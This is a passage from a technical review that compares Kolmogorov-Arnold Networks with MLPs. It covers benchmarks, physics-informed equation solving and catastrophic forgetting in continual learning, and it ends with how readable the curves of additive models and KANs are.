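The MLP won on all eight image datasets under both rules. On tabular data it won six, tied one and lost one, but the average gap of 0.2 percentage points is too small to matter for most purposes. The audio result is weak evidence about either design, because both networks got more than four fifths of the examples wrong.

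The two rules gave different results on one of the text datasets, CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The KAN seemed better at equal parameters and the MLP at equal FLOPs. The results differed more on the formulas, which Yu and colleagues took from the special functions in the original paper. At equal parameters, the KAN did better on seven of eight. At equal FLOPs, it did better on two, worse on one and roughly the same on the other five.

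At equal parameter counts, a KAN has fewer hidden nodes than an MLP, which helps to explain the image results. A KAN with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, 16 hidden nodes and ten outputs has about 114,000 parameters at nine per edge. An MLP with as many parameters has 144 hidden nodes. The KAN reduces the image to 16 sums, while the MLP computes 144, each of which can respond to a different pattern.

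Yu and colleagues recorded the best test accuracy each network reached at any point in training, which overstates the accuracy of both KANs and MLPs. Most networks trained for only 20 passes through the data, which may have put whichever kind learns more slowly at a disadvantage. When the researchers repeated part of the comparison with LBFGS, the optimiser Liu and colleagues had used, the winners stayed largely the same. The MLP kept its lead on two image datasets and one tabular dataset, and the KAN kept its lead on a tabular dataset of incomes.

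### Moving the spline to the nodes

To test which part of the KAN produced its advantage, Yu and colleagues gave an MLP learned B-splines as activation functions. Each curve sat at a node, and an ordinary weight matrix connected the nodes. With hidden layers of 10 or 20 nodes, chosen to make room for the extra parameters, this network matched or beat the KAN on all eight formulas.

A more detailed version of the experiment used two image datasets and the two tabular datasets on which the plain MLP had not won. Adding splines to the MLP brought it level with the KAN on the tabular datasets but improved it little on the image datasets. Whether the splines came before or after the weights made no significant difference, nor did giving each connection its own spline instead of sharing one among all connections at a node.

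The modified MLP is close to the learnable activation network of Liu and colleagues, who had found it less accurate than a KAN in preliminary tests. Yu and colleagues tested more functions and controlled for size, so their result is the stronger evidence. It suggests that the accuracy on formulas comes from having learnable curves, wherever they are in the network. But the case for readability depends on having one curve per connection, so a user who wants only accuracy may have no reason to use a separate curve for each.

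### A review built on the same numbers

Hou and colleagues give the harshest assessment of KANs in the September 2025 revision of their review. They conclude that KANs beat MLPs "only in symbolic regression tasks" and take 1.36 to 100 times as long to train. They use "symbolic regression" to mean fitting data generated from formulas, which does not require the network to recover the formula.

The review's averages by domain come from Yu and colleagues, so it is not a second, independent test. The review also states that KANs require about 11 times as many parameters as MLPs. That figure comes from Yu and colleagues' formula for parameters per edge, G+k+3, with G=5 and k=3. It applies to two networks of the same shape and does not measure how many parameters each needs to reach the same accuracy.

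Hou and colleagues attribute the pattern to smoothness, arguing that mathematical formulas are smooth and suit splines, while photographs contain sharp edges and textures. But each spline in a KAN's first layer acts on the brightness of a single pixel, and a sharp edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't require any curve in the network to be sharp. The explanation also fits poorly with the experiments by Wang and colleagues described in the previous section, where KANs fitted rough functions better than MLPs did and smooth ones worse.

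### Differential equations

Liu and colleagues' Poisson experiment used a physics-informed network, which is a network trained to satisfy a differential equation. Many researchers have since replaced the MLP in such networks with a KAN.

Shukla, Toscano and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive and FAIR comparison between MLP and KAN representations*, found that the original B-spline KANs lacked accuracy and efficiency on such problems. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) summarises their other main finding, that KANs can be unstable and sensitive to grid size and spline order. The notes recommend a modern MLP in many cases as a more robust baseline that needs less compute.

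In a newer benchmark, however, the KAN had a lower error than the ordinary network on all nine equations tested. Dzimah, Rubio Herranz and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, used Liu's original software and matched the number of parameters, roughly 100 to 200 for equations in one variable and 700 for those in two. They trained each network from ten random starts. The table shows results for four of the equations, with errors as a percentage of the size of the true solution.

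| Equation | Best MLP | Best KAN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic growth | 0.077% | 0.0019% | 40 |
| Airy | 0.70% | 0.023% | 30 |
| Poisson | 0.195% | 0.082% | 2.4 |
| Heat | 0.85% | 0.45% | 1.9 |

The KAN's results also varied much less between random starts. This is good evidence for KANs at equal parameters on small, smooth problems, but the MLPs may not have been well tuned. Dzimah and colleagues trained both networks with the same learning rate, and on the logistic equation MLPs with two, three and four hidden layers had average errors of 60%, 80% and 90%. These averages and their spreads are consistent with six, eight and nine of the ten runs having dropped almost at once to y = 0, which satisfies the equation y′ = y(1−y) but is not the solution that starts at 0.1. A different learning rate might have prevented this. The best MLP, with one hidden layer, did not fail this way but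 still did worse than the KAN by a factor of 40.

The benchmark also gives both networks the same number of training steps and doesn't account for training time. Dzimah and colleagues defend this by arguing that accuracy often matters more than speed in research. If an MLP trains ten times as fast as a KAN, it could take 100,000 steps on the logistic equation in the time the KAN takes 10,000.

Other researchers train networks to predict an equation's solution from a whole function, such as the starting shape of a wave. Pant, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MLPs and KANs for data-driven learning in physical problems*, using both shallow networks (one hidden layer) and deep ones. The errors are again percentages.

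| Problem | Shallow MLP | Shallow KAN | Deep MLP | Deep KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation (waves) | 23.1 | 2.45 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Darcy flow, one dimension | 2.89 | 0.39 | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Elastic plate | 2.93 | 1.35 | 1.1 | 0.84 |
| Darcy flow, two dimensions | 20.7 | 23.2 | 19.7 | 23.3 |

On Burgers' equation, KANs have a large lead over MLPs when the networks are shallow but almost none when they are deep, so a user who can choose a deep MLP would lose very little. On two-dimensional Darcy flow, the KANs reached much lower training errors than the MLPs but higher test errors, which means they overfitted.

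Pant and colleagues did not match the networks' parameter counts. In the shallow Burgers test, the part that takes the starting wave as input has 201,000 weights in the MLP and about 41,000 edges in the KAN, or about 330,000 spline coefficients if the grid had the program's default of five intervals. The comparison therefore supports a claim about shallow networks, but not about which design makes better use of its parameters.

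### A separable term and a product

Physicists often know most of an equation and want to learn the missing part. In *Empirical Stability Analysis of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Hard-Constrained Recurrent Physics-Informed Discovery*, Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2026) built the known physics of two oscillators into a simulation and used a network to supply the missing term in each. For the Duffing oscillator, the term was −0.3x³, which depends only on position x. For the Van der Pol oscillator, it was (1−x²)v, a product involving both position and velocity v.

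They trained each network from 100 random starts and compared the learned term with the true one over a grid of positions and velocities. The score, R², is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a network that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. In one-step training, the network predicts the next moment from the true current state. In full training, the simulation runs forward from the network's own predictions, and the network is trained on the error over the whole run.

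| Network | Parameters | x³ term, one-step | Product, one-step | x³ term, full | Product, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | 120 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| KAN | 240 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| KAN, deeper | 880 | −3.15 | −0.30 | unstable | 0.75 |
| MLP | 105 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| MLP | 337 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| MLP | 4,417 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Small KANs handled the x³ term but did not clearly beat MLPs of similar size. In one-step training they did poorly on the product, and larger KANs did worse while larger MLPs improved. The result also depended heavily on the grid and sparsity settings, with the average score on the product ranging from 0.70 to −5.2 across seven combinations.

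In their abstract, Spotorno and colleagues report "consistent failure on multiplicative terms", which overstates their results. With full training, the smallest KAN scored 0.74 on the product and the smallest MLP 0.62, although the margins of error overlap. At the next size up, the MLPs again did better.

The cause is training, since a small KAN can represent this product exactly. The multiplication network from the first section computes (1−x²)v with six edges if the parabola 1−x² replaces each of the two straight lines that leave x. At ten parameters per edge, the smallest KAN in the study had twelve edges. Spotorno and colleagues also blame unstable optimisation, made worse by errors that build up as the simulation runs. They used the original B-spline KAN and leave open whether later variants would do better.

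### What defenders can answer

The original claim covered small scientific tasks, so a KAN that loses at classifying photographs does not contradict it. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) explains why KANs might have an advantage on such tasks. When each input has its own structure, one-variable functions can exploit it, and the error can fall faster per parameter. The KANs' seven wins out of eight at equal parameter counts in Yu and colleagues' test fit this account. However, the ties on Feynman's formulas and the trouble with the Van der Pol product show that not every small scientific problem favours a KAN.

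Defenders of KANs can also object that the early comparisons were based on slow code. Yu and colleagues counted FLOPs for a program that does not share bump values. For a KAN of shape [2,5,5,1] with G=3 and k=3, sharing them reduces the count from 8,160 operations to at most about 2,900. A recount would probably turn some of the five ties on formulas into wins for the KAN. It would not change the image results, because the MLP also won those at equal parameter counts, which do not depend on how fast the code is.

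Another reply is that performance depends more on the basis functions than on whether the network is called a KAN. Abueidda, Pantidis and Mobasher (2025), in *DeepOKAN*, replaced the B-splines with Gaussians and predicted the solutions of several mechanics problems more accurately than the usual MLP-based design. Poor results with B-splines therefore do not show that every KAN would perform poorly. But an MLP can use a good basis too, as Yu and colleagues' spline experiment showed, so a gain that comes from the basis is not evidence that the KAN's connections are better.

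Wang describes tests in which the KAN team compared KANs with stronger networks than plain MLPs at reproducing an image. One of these networks received waves of many frequencies as extra inputs. The team matched each network to the KAN once by width and once by parameter count, which required making the other network √10, or about 3.2, times as wide as the KAN. The KAN reproduced the image more faithfully both times. But these KANs took far longer to train than a plain MLP, so the result might not hold if the networks had equal training time.

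### When the rule picks the winner

On MNIST, the KAN of Liu and colleagues narrowly beat an MLP of the same shape, but when Yu and colleagues matched parameters or FLOPs instead, the MLP won. These results are compatible because the KAN has about ten times as many parameters as an MLP of the same shape. The outcome on special functions also depends on what is matched, as the KAN has a clear lead at equal parameters that nearly disappears at equal FLOPs.

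The MLP is better at classifying images under both of Yu and colleagues' rules. At equal parameters, the KAN is better at reproducing an image, and the number of inputs may explain the difference. A network that reproduces an image needs only the two coordinates of a point, while one that classifies it receives hundreds or thousands of pixels. Most of the KAN's clear wins at equal parameters, on special functions and differential equations as well as image reproduction, involve one or two inputs. With so few inputs, a KAN has enough parameters to give each one a detailed curve. But the MLPs mostly won on the Van der Pol term, which also has only two inputs, so having few inputs doesn't guarantee that a KAN will do better.

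*Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) is an extreme case of the same pattern. In cubing numbers, the KAN had a mean squared error of 15 and the MLP 2,600, although the MLP used over a hundred times as many operations. But a KAN with one input and one output can be a single spline, and a cubic spline can represent a cube exactly. On a table of wine measurements, the KAN was 98.4% accurate and the MLP 96.3%, but the KAN used five to six times as many operations.

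*Physics-Informed Deep Learning in Oncology*, an October 2026 review, still describes the benefits of KANs for differential equations as problem dependent and calls for careful benchmarking. Comparisons at equal training time are needed most. Dzimah and colleagues got their favourable results at equal parameters and equal steps, but a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing time would want to know whether an MLP could catch up by using the time it saves for more training.

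## Does it forget less when trained on tasks in sequence?

A neural network that has learned the digits 0 to 4 and then trains only on 5 to 9 often can no longer recognise a 0. Developers can prevent this catastrophic forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, but that takes more computing time and requires them to keep the old data.

Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs can avoid forgetting earlier tasks because their splines are local. If so, this would also help people who interpret the curves, because a stretch they had already interpreted would stay the same while the network learned about other inputs.

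### How far one training point reaches

Gradient descent changes each spline coefficient in proportion to the height of its bump at the training point. If the bump is zero there, the coefficient doesn't change. At most four cubic bumps are nonzero at any point, so one training point changes at most four coefficients on an edge, however many the edge has.

On the grid from the first section, with five intervals between −1 and 1, the four bumps that cover x = 0 have heights of 1/48, 23/48, 23/48 and 1/48. A training step that raises the spline by 0.1 at x = 0 also raises it by 0.054 at x = 0.4 and by 0.004 at x = 0.8. With 100 intervals, the same step has no effect on the spline beyond a distance of 0.06 from x = 0. A correction therefore stays local only if the grid is fine. In an MLP, the same correction changes weights that also affect the output far from x = 0.

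The other two parameters of an edge are not local. Raising the silu weight w_b by 0.1 raises the curve by 0.073 at x = 1 and lowers it by 0.027 at x = −1. Changing w_s rescales the whole spline, including parts that earlier tasks shaped.

### Five peaks and a single spline

In the five-peak experiment from the first section, the KAN kept the peaks it had already learned, while the MLP lost them. Lee, Gomes and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Still Catastrophically Forget but Differently from MLP*. They point out that the KAN was a single high-resolution spline from input to output, with no hidden layer. The experiment therefore confirms that splines are local, which follows from their definition, but does not test a network of them.

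Earlier evidence gave some support to Liu and colleagues' own caution about harder tasks. Two years before their paper, *KASAM* (van Deventer, Janse van Rensburg and Bosman, 2022) tested a model that adds up one spline per input. The model retained earlier tasks well, though not perfectly. Extending it with the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem so that it could approximate any continuous function made it more prone to forgetting.

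### More inputs and more layers

Each spline in a KAN is local in only one variable. Suppose a network computes φ₁(x) + φ₂(y), and its first task has data near the points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8). The second task has data only near (0.2, 0.8), far from both. To raise the output there by 1, training raises φ₁ near 0.2 and φ₂ near 0.8 by 0.5 each. But the output at (0.2, 0.2) also depends on φ₁ near 0.2, and the output at (0.8, 0.8) also depends on φ₂ near 0.8, so both are now wrong by 0.5.

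Lee and colleagues call this "spline input overlap". Images are an extreme case, because a pixel can take the same range of brightness whatever object the picture shows. Hidden layers add more overlap. In the multiplication network from the first section, the inputs (3, 2) and (1, 4) both reach node A as 5, so they use the same point on the next curve. Training on a new task also changes the first layer's curves, which moves old inputs to different points on the second layer's curves.

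Overlap can also be useful. Lee and colleagues note that a network can reuse what it has learned about lines in images only if new images pass through the same parts of its splines. A network without any overlap would forget nothing, but what it had learned would not help with new tasks.

Van Deventer (2024) proves in *Distal Interference* that a model must be exponentially large if training it in one region is never to change its output in distant ones. For example, a table with ten intervals per input needs a million entries for six inputs. A KAN avoids this growth by sharing its curves among many combinations of inputs, but this sharing lets tasks interfere.

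Cheon (2026), in *KAN-CL*, measured how much protection remains in practice by scoring, from 0 to 1, how strongly training on one task would change the outputs on another. On five sets of image tasks, untrained KANs scored between 0.76 and 0.90, and MLPs with the same number of parameters scored between 0.83 and 0.96. The splines reduced the interference by only 6% to 18%.

### Tests without added protection

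Yu and colleagues split the MNIST digits into three tasks and trained each network on them in turn, with one pass through the data per task. The input did not indicate which task an image came from, so the network had to classify each image as one of all ten digits. The table shows the accuracy on each task after training on the last one, for the largest networks under each matching rule.

| Held equal | Network | Digits 0–2 | Digits 3–5 | Digits 6–9 |
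|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million parameters | KAN | 0% | 0% | 95.1% |
| | MLP | 74.5% | 64.6% | 87.7% |
| 3.7 million FLOPs | KAN | 0% | 0% | 95.9% |
| | MLP | 50.5% | 55.0% | 95.4% |

The KAN scored zero on the first two tasks at every size tested. At equal parameters, the MLP may have forgotten less partly because it learned less of the last task. But at equal FLOPs, both networks learned the last task about equally well, and the MLP still recognised about half of the earlier digits.

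Lee and colleagues made the problem easier by telling the network which task each example belonged to. They measured R², averaged over the tasks seen so far. When each task was one of 34 Feynman formulas, the KAN scored 0.70 and the MLP 0.79. On wind-power forecasts split into eight three-month periods, the KAN scored 0.63 and the MLP 0.65. The KAN did better at predicting river levels and rainfall from radar images, with 0.16 against 0.11, but both scores are poor and the KAN had more than five times as many parameters.

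Lee and colleagues suspect that KANs forget more because they are narrow. Wide networks tend to forget less, since each training step leaves more of their parameters almost unchanged. With a fixed number of parameters, a finer grid means fewer nodes, so making the splines more local also makes the network narrower.

On MNIST, Cheon found that the unprotected KAN forgot more than the MLP when the tasks were different digits or different rotations of the images, but less when each task shuffled the pixels in a new order.

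### A theory of overlap

In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict forgetting from the overlap between tasks. For each edge, they defined a task's support as the inputs for which the edge function is not zero, and the overlap between two tasks as the length that their supports share.

Their theorems state that a KAN forgets nothing if no edge has overlap. Otherwise, error on the old task increases by at most an amount proportional to the largest overlap on any edge. This limit rises with the number of edges and the steepness of their curves. Overlaps with several later tasks add up until they cover the whole support, after which further tasks cannot raise the limit. If the supports are random intervals, the expected overlap is the product of their lengths, so intervals of length 0.2 and 0.5 share 0.1 on average.

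These theorems have little bearing on a standard KAN. Its silu term is nonzero everywhere except at x = 0, so the overlap is never zero under this definition. The proof in the full version of *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) also does not multiply a change in an early layer by the slopes of the later curves, which can enlarge the change's effect on the output.

From another theorem, Rahman and colleagues conclude that forgetting grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the examples vary, but their formula implies the opposite. It gives an expected overlap of order r^(d_i+d_j), where d_i and d_j are the dimensions of the two tasks and r is the size of a support. The inputs run from 0 to 1, so r is normally below 1 and the overlap shrinks as the dimensions grow. With r = 0.5, it falls from about 0.06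 for two tasks of dimension 2 to about one millionth for two of dimension 10.

### Addition and images

Rahman and colleagues then tested KANs on five addition tasks, in which the network added 1 to other digits, then 2, and so on up to 5. In the binary version, a small KAN received two bits and a carry at each step. Its error on the earlier tasks rose by less than one millionth over the whole sequence.

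Locality is probably not the reason. Two bits and a carry have only eight combinations, and the first task already contains seven of them. The later tasks mostly repeat the same rule, and training on the first task alone also reduced the error on the other four.

When the network received whole decimal digits instead, it clearly forgot earlier tasks. Finer grids reduced the forgetting. After all five tasks, forgetting of the second was 0.67 with 10 grid intervals and 0.44 with 20. Forgetting also rose in proportion to the total overlap with later tasks, with a ratio between 0.15 and 0.18 across tasks and grids. This is reasonable evidence that overlap matters, although total overlap also grows with the number of later tasks.

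Rahman and colleagues compared a transformer with KAN layers to one with MLP layers on images. They trained the MLP version with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters in proportion to their importance for earlier tasks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the KAN version kept 100% accuracy on the first task after learning a second, with up to eight images per task, while the MLP version fell to about 80%. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, the MLP version forgot less. Tasks had at most 20 images. Both versions forgot much more when they had more layers.

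To test the effect of dimension, Rahman and colleagues also shrank the images and reduced their number of brightness levels. They defined dimension as the base-2 logarithm of the product of the number of pixels and the number of levels, and found that the logarithm of forgetting rose in proportion to it. But doubling the number of pixels adds only one to this dimension and, by their figures, increases forgetting by less than 20%, which is much slower growth than "exponential" suggests.

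### Editing facts in a language model

Developers sometimes need to correct individual facts in a language model without retraining it. They often use LoRA, which leaves a large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices A and B beside it, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. LoRA's rank is the number of values that pass from A to B. In KAN-LoRA, Rahman and colleagues replaced both thin matrices with KAN layers.

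They added the two kinds of adapter to the last two layers of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. The models learned five batches of two to five facts, using EWC with both kinds of adapter. The table gives the accuracy on the first four batches after training on the fifth, averaged over the two models, two collections of facts and four batch sizes.

| Rank | KAN-LoRA | Ordinary LoRA |
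|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 58% |
| 16 | 49% | 41% |

Rahman and colleagues write that the KAN adapters "consistently outperform" ordinary ones at rank 16. The KAN adapters were ahead in 35 of 48 comparisons after three to five batches, a clear but inconsistent lead. At rank 8, where both adapters forgot less, there was almost no difference. The KAN adapters also had about nine times as many trainable parameters at rank 8, with 2.6 million compared with 0.28 million in the smaller model. The experiment had no ordinary adapter of equal size, so it cannot show that the splines caused the advantage at rank 16.

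### When earlier tasks survive

Without added protection against forgetting, KANs have clearly retained earlier tasks when each task used a separate range of a single input, and when the tasks all followed one rule, as in binary addition. In most other successful cases, researchers combined the KAN with a method that limits changes to important parameters.

KANs often do better than MLPs when trained with such methods. Lee and colleagues tested EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI), which estimates a parameter's importance from its effect on the error during training. The scores are again average R².

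| Tasks | KAN, EWC | MLP, EWC | KAN, SI | MLP, SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman formulas | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Wind power | 0.709 | 0.680 | 0.733 | 0.699 |
| River radar | 0.289 | 0.217 | 0.464 | 0.446 |

They attribute the improvement mainly to the splines' flexibility and only possibly to their locality. They also doubt that such modest gains justify the added complexity of KANs.

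Cheon's method uses locality directly. After each task, it scores every spline coefficient by how much the task relied on that coefficient, and later training pulls the important ones back towards their old values. Coefficients that the task did not use stay free to change. Cheon tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, divided into ten tasks. The KAN served only as the final classifier, after an ordinary image network.

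Protecting the KAN alone reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 21 percentage points to 17. Also protecting the image network with EWC reduced it to 1 point, compared with 3 points for EWC applied to a whole network. With an MLP classifier, the loss was 37 points, which Cheon takes as evidence for the KAN's structure. But the MLP classifier was unprotected, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the splines from the effect of protecting them.

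The benefit can also be very small when the image network is already good. *KAC* (2025) replaces the linear classifier in existing continual-learning methods with a KAN that uses Gaussian-like bumps. On CIFAR-100, with image networks pretrained on other data, this raised one method's average accuracy from 84.80% to 85.74% and lowered another's from 83.78% to 83.71%.

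## What can be read from one-variable curves in additive models?

Statisticians were interpreting one-variable curves long before anyone trained a KAN. In 1986 Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the generalized additive model (GAM), which predicts with a sum of one-variable functions, one for each input:

g(E[y]) = β + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_n(x_n)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a constant and each f_i is a learned curve, called a shape function. The modeller chooses the link function g in advance. For a quantity such as a price, g usually leaves the value unchanged. For a probability p, g is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)).

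If x_1 changes from a to b while the other inputs stay the same, the right-hand side changes by f_1(b) − f_1(a). The other inputs do not appear in this difference, so the plot of f_1 shows everything the model does with x_1. On the log-odds scale, a rise of 1 in the curve multiplies the odds by about 2.7 for every patient. This raises a 10% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 73%.

The heights of the curves are ambiguous, as in a KAN layer. Modellers settle this by shifting each curve so that its average over the training data is zero.

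### Neural additive models and one-layer KANs

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) learned each shape function with its own small neural network. Each network takes a single input and typically has three hidden layers. They trained the networks together and summed their outputs. Readers don't need to understand the networks' weights, because plotting each network's output against its input gives "an exact description" of how the model predicts.

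The additive form can reduce accuracy. The neural additive model had an error of 0.562 when predicting Californian house prices, compared with 0.492 for an unrestricted deep network. The two scored almost the same when predicting deaths in intensive care, at 0.830 and 0.832 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an established additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees, performed about as well as the neural version on both tasks.

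Adding functions of two inputs, f_ij(x_i, x_j), recovers some of the lost accuracy, and a person can view these functions as heat maps. But a reader then needs an input's heat maps as well as its curve to know its full effect. In one such model of deaths from pneumonia, the age curve shows low risk for young adults, while the heat map of age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients.

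A KAN without hidden nodes, of shape [n,1], computes Σ φ_i(x_i), so it is a generalized additive model (GAM) whose curves are splines, as they were in many early GAMs. Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh (2024), in *KAN we improve on HEP classification tasks?*, trained such a KAN to recognise a type of particle collision. Each curve resembled the logarithm of the ratio between how often an input value occurs in that type of collision and how often it occurs in the others. Theory predicts this, since the correct log-odds are exactly a sum of such curves when the inputs are independent within each class. In deeper KANs, the first-layer curves looked different.

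### What the curves have revealed

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a simpler system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have put them in danger. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They chose logistic regression instead because they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

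In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten pair terms to data from that project. It predicted slightly better than logistic regression or random forests, and its asthma plot again showed a lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. An expert can repair such a model by setting a term to zero or redrawing its curve.

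Whether the asthma curve needs repair depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) points out in a talk that the original model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under normal care, but not for a doctor deciding whom to treat.

Curves can also expose faults in the data. In the intensive-care model of Agarwal and colleagues, risk dropped suddenly where a measure of oxygen uptake equalled 332. Most patients had never had their uptake measured, and the dataset listed the average, 332, instead. Doctors tend to skip the test for patients who seem healthy, so the dip reflected the low risk of untested patients. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant normal or not measured. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where the curve looked flat.

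A KAN's smooth splines might have hidden some of these details. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses EBMs to look for jumps in risk where doctors change treatment, on the grounds that spline models and neural networks miss them. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, whose patients are 18 to 106 years old, has small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. A KAN with five grid intervals would blur both jumps, because each interval would span 17.6 years.

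Predictive accuracy does not always show which version of a curve is right. Agarwal and colleagues trained their intensive-care model once with ordinary hidden units and once with units designed to learn jumps. The two versions predicted about equally well, but the second produced much more jagged curves.

### Do people read the curves correctly?

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested twelve doctors at a German university hospital. After a ten-minute video, the doctors answered questions about four one-variable plots and four two-variable plots from a model of deaths in intensive care.

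The doctors read values off the plots correctly 91% of the time. They also judged whether statements about the plots were true, such as whether risk rises above a certain breathing rate, and were right 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They typically rated their confidence as "certain", so they probably didn't notice some of their errors. They complained most often about curves that fluctuate and about heat maps with faint differences. The first complaint would apply equally to the wavy curves that a KAN can learn from noisy data.

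The doctors also had to decide which plots to keep in the model, and their agreement was no better than chance (0.01 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). Some kept doubtful curves and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only curves that matched their medical knowledge. This disagreement is a serious problem for the idea that experts will repair a readable model, because the repaired model would depend on the expert. But the study was small and did not measure whether the doctors' choices improved or worsened the predictions.

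### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example and that the correct prediction is 2x₁. The three pairs of curves below fit the training data perfectly, but they give different predictions when x₁ and x₂ differ.

| Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2x₂ | 2 | 4 |
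| 5x₁ | −3x₂ | 2 | −1 |

x₂ has no effect, a positive effect or a negative effect, depending on the pair. Each plot describes its own model exactly, but the data give no reason to prefer one model to another.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It arises whenever some combination of curves, not all zero, adds up to a constant on the data, because adding that combination to the model doesn't change its predictions there. The inputs need not be equal or even correlated. If x₂ is always |x₁|, a V-shaped curve for x₁ can replace a straight line for x₂. When the inputs are strongly but not exactly related, different sets of curves no longer fit exactly equally well, but noise or the random start of training can determine which set the model learns.

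In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) trained neural additive models with a penalty on the correlation between the outputs of different curves. They tested it on data in which the target was x₁ and x₂ was an exact copy of x₁. The models used both inputs without the penalty and tended to use only one with it, but which one varied between random starts. When the correlation between the inputs was 0.9, the models chose x₁, the correct input, more often.

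Agarwal and colleagues prefer the opposite solution, which is to spread an effect over all the related inputs. They encourage this by randomly switching off inputs during training. Either method makes the curves more consistent, but the curves then partly reflect the analyst's preference.

The sparsity penalty of a KAN also selects among such decompositions. It rules out 5x₁ − 3x₂, whose two parts are together four times as large as 2x₁, but it is equal for 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The entropy penalty, which favours few edges, rules out x₁ + x₂ but is the same for 2x₁ and 2x₂.

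Real data often contain groups of correlated inputs. The model in the doctors' study included the total score on a coma scale and the three partial scores that make it up, each with its own curve. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that a person has to interpret such curves together, which removes much of the benefit of having separate ones. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated input and retraining the model would change the other curves.

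### What a second layer takes away

A KAN of shape [2,1,1] can compute exp(x+y). The functions on the edges from x and y are straight lines with slope 1, the hidden node adds their outputs to get h = x+y, and the last edge applies the exponential.

The same function can be written in many other ways. For any nonzero a, replace h with h′ = a·h + b and let the last edge apply exp((h′ − b)/a). The output is the same for every x and y. With a = 10 and b = 3, the first-layer curves become 10x + 3 and 10y, ten times as steep as before. With a = −1 and b = 0, they become −x and −y, which fall even though the output rises with both inputs. The axis of a hidden node therefore has no fixed unit or direction, and a first-layer curve means little without the next curve. Comparing curves that enter the same node is safer, because if the line from x is twice as steep as the line from y, it stays so for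 every a.

Choosing a and b by convention, as modellers do when they centre the curves of a GAM, would fix the axis, but the inputs would still not have separate effects because the outer function transforms the sum of their curves nonlinearly. The table shows what happens when x rises from 0 to 1.

| y | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 1.72 |
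| 2 | 7.39 | 20.09 | 12.70 |

The edge from x is the same straight line in all three rows. A GAM for probabilities also applies a nonlinear function to its sum, but the modeller knows the link function from the start, so the sum has a unit, the log-odds. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026) point out in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* that a KAN with one hidden node is a GAM with an unknown link function. In this example, taking the logarithm of the output gives back x+y, and on that scale each curve again describes the full effect of its input.

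A network with more hidden nodes may have no output scale on which each input has a separate effect. In the network that multiplies x by y, for example, raising x by 1 raises the output by 2 when y is 2 and lowers it by 2 when y is −2. No rescaling of the output can make the effect of x independent of y.

Sometimes a user only needs to know the direction of an effect. If every curve on every path from an input to the output rises, the output rises with that input. Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, studied catastrophe bonds, whose investors can lose money when a disaster strikes, and derived conditions on a KAN's edge functions that guarantee the bond's price moves in the right direction when an input changes.

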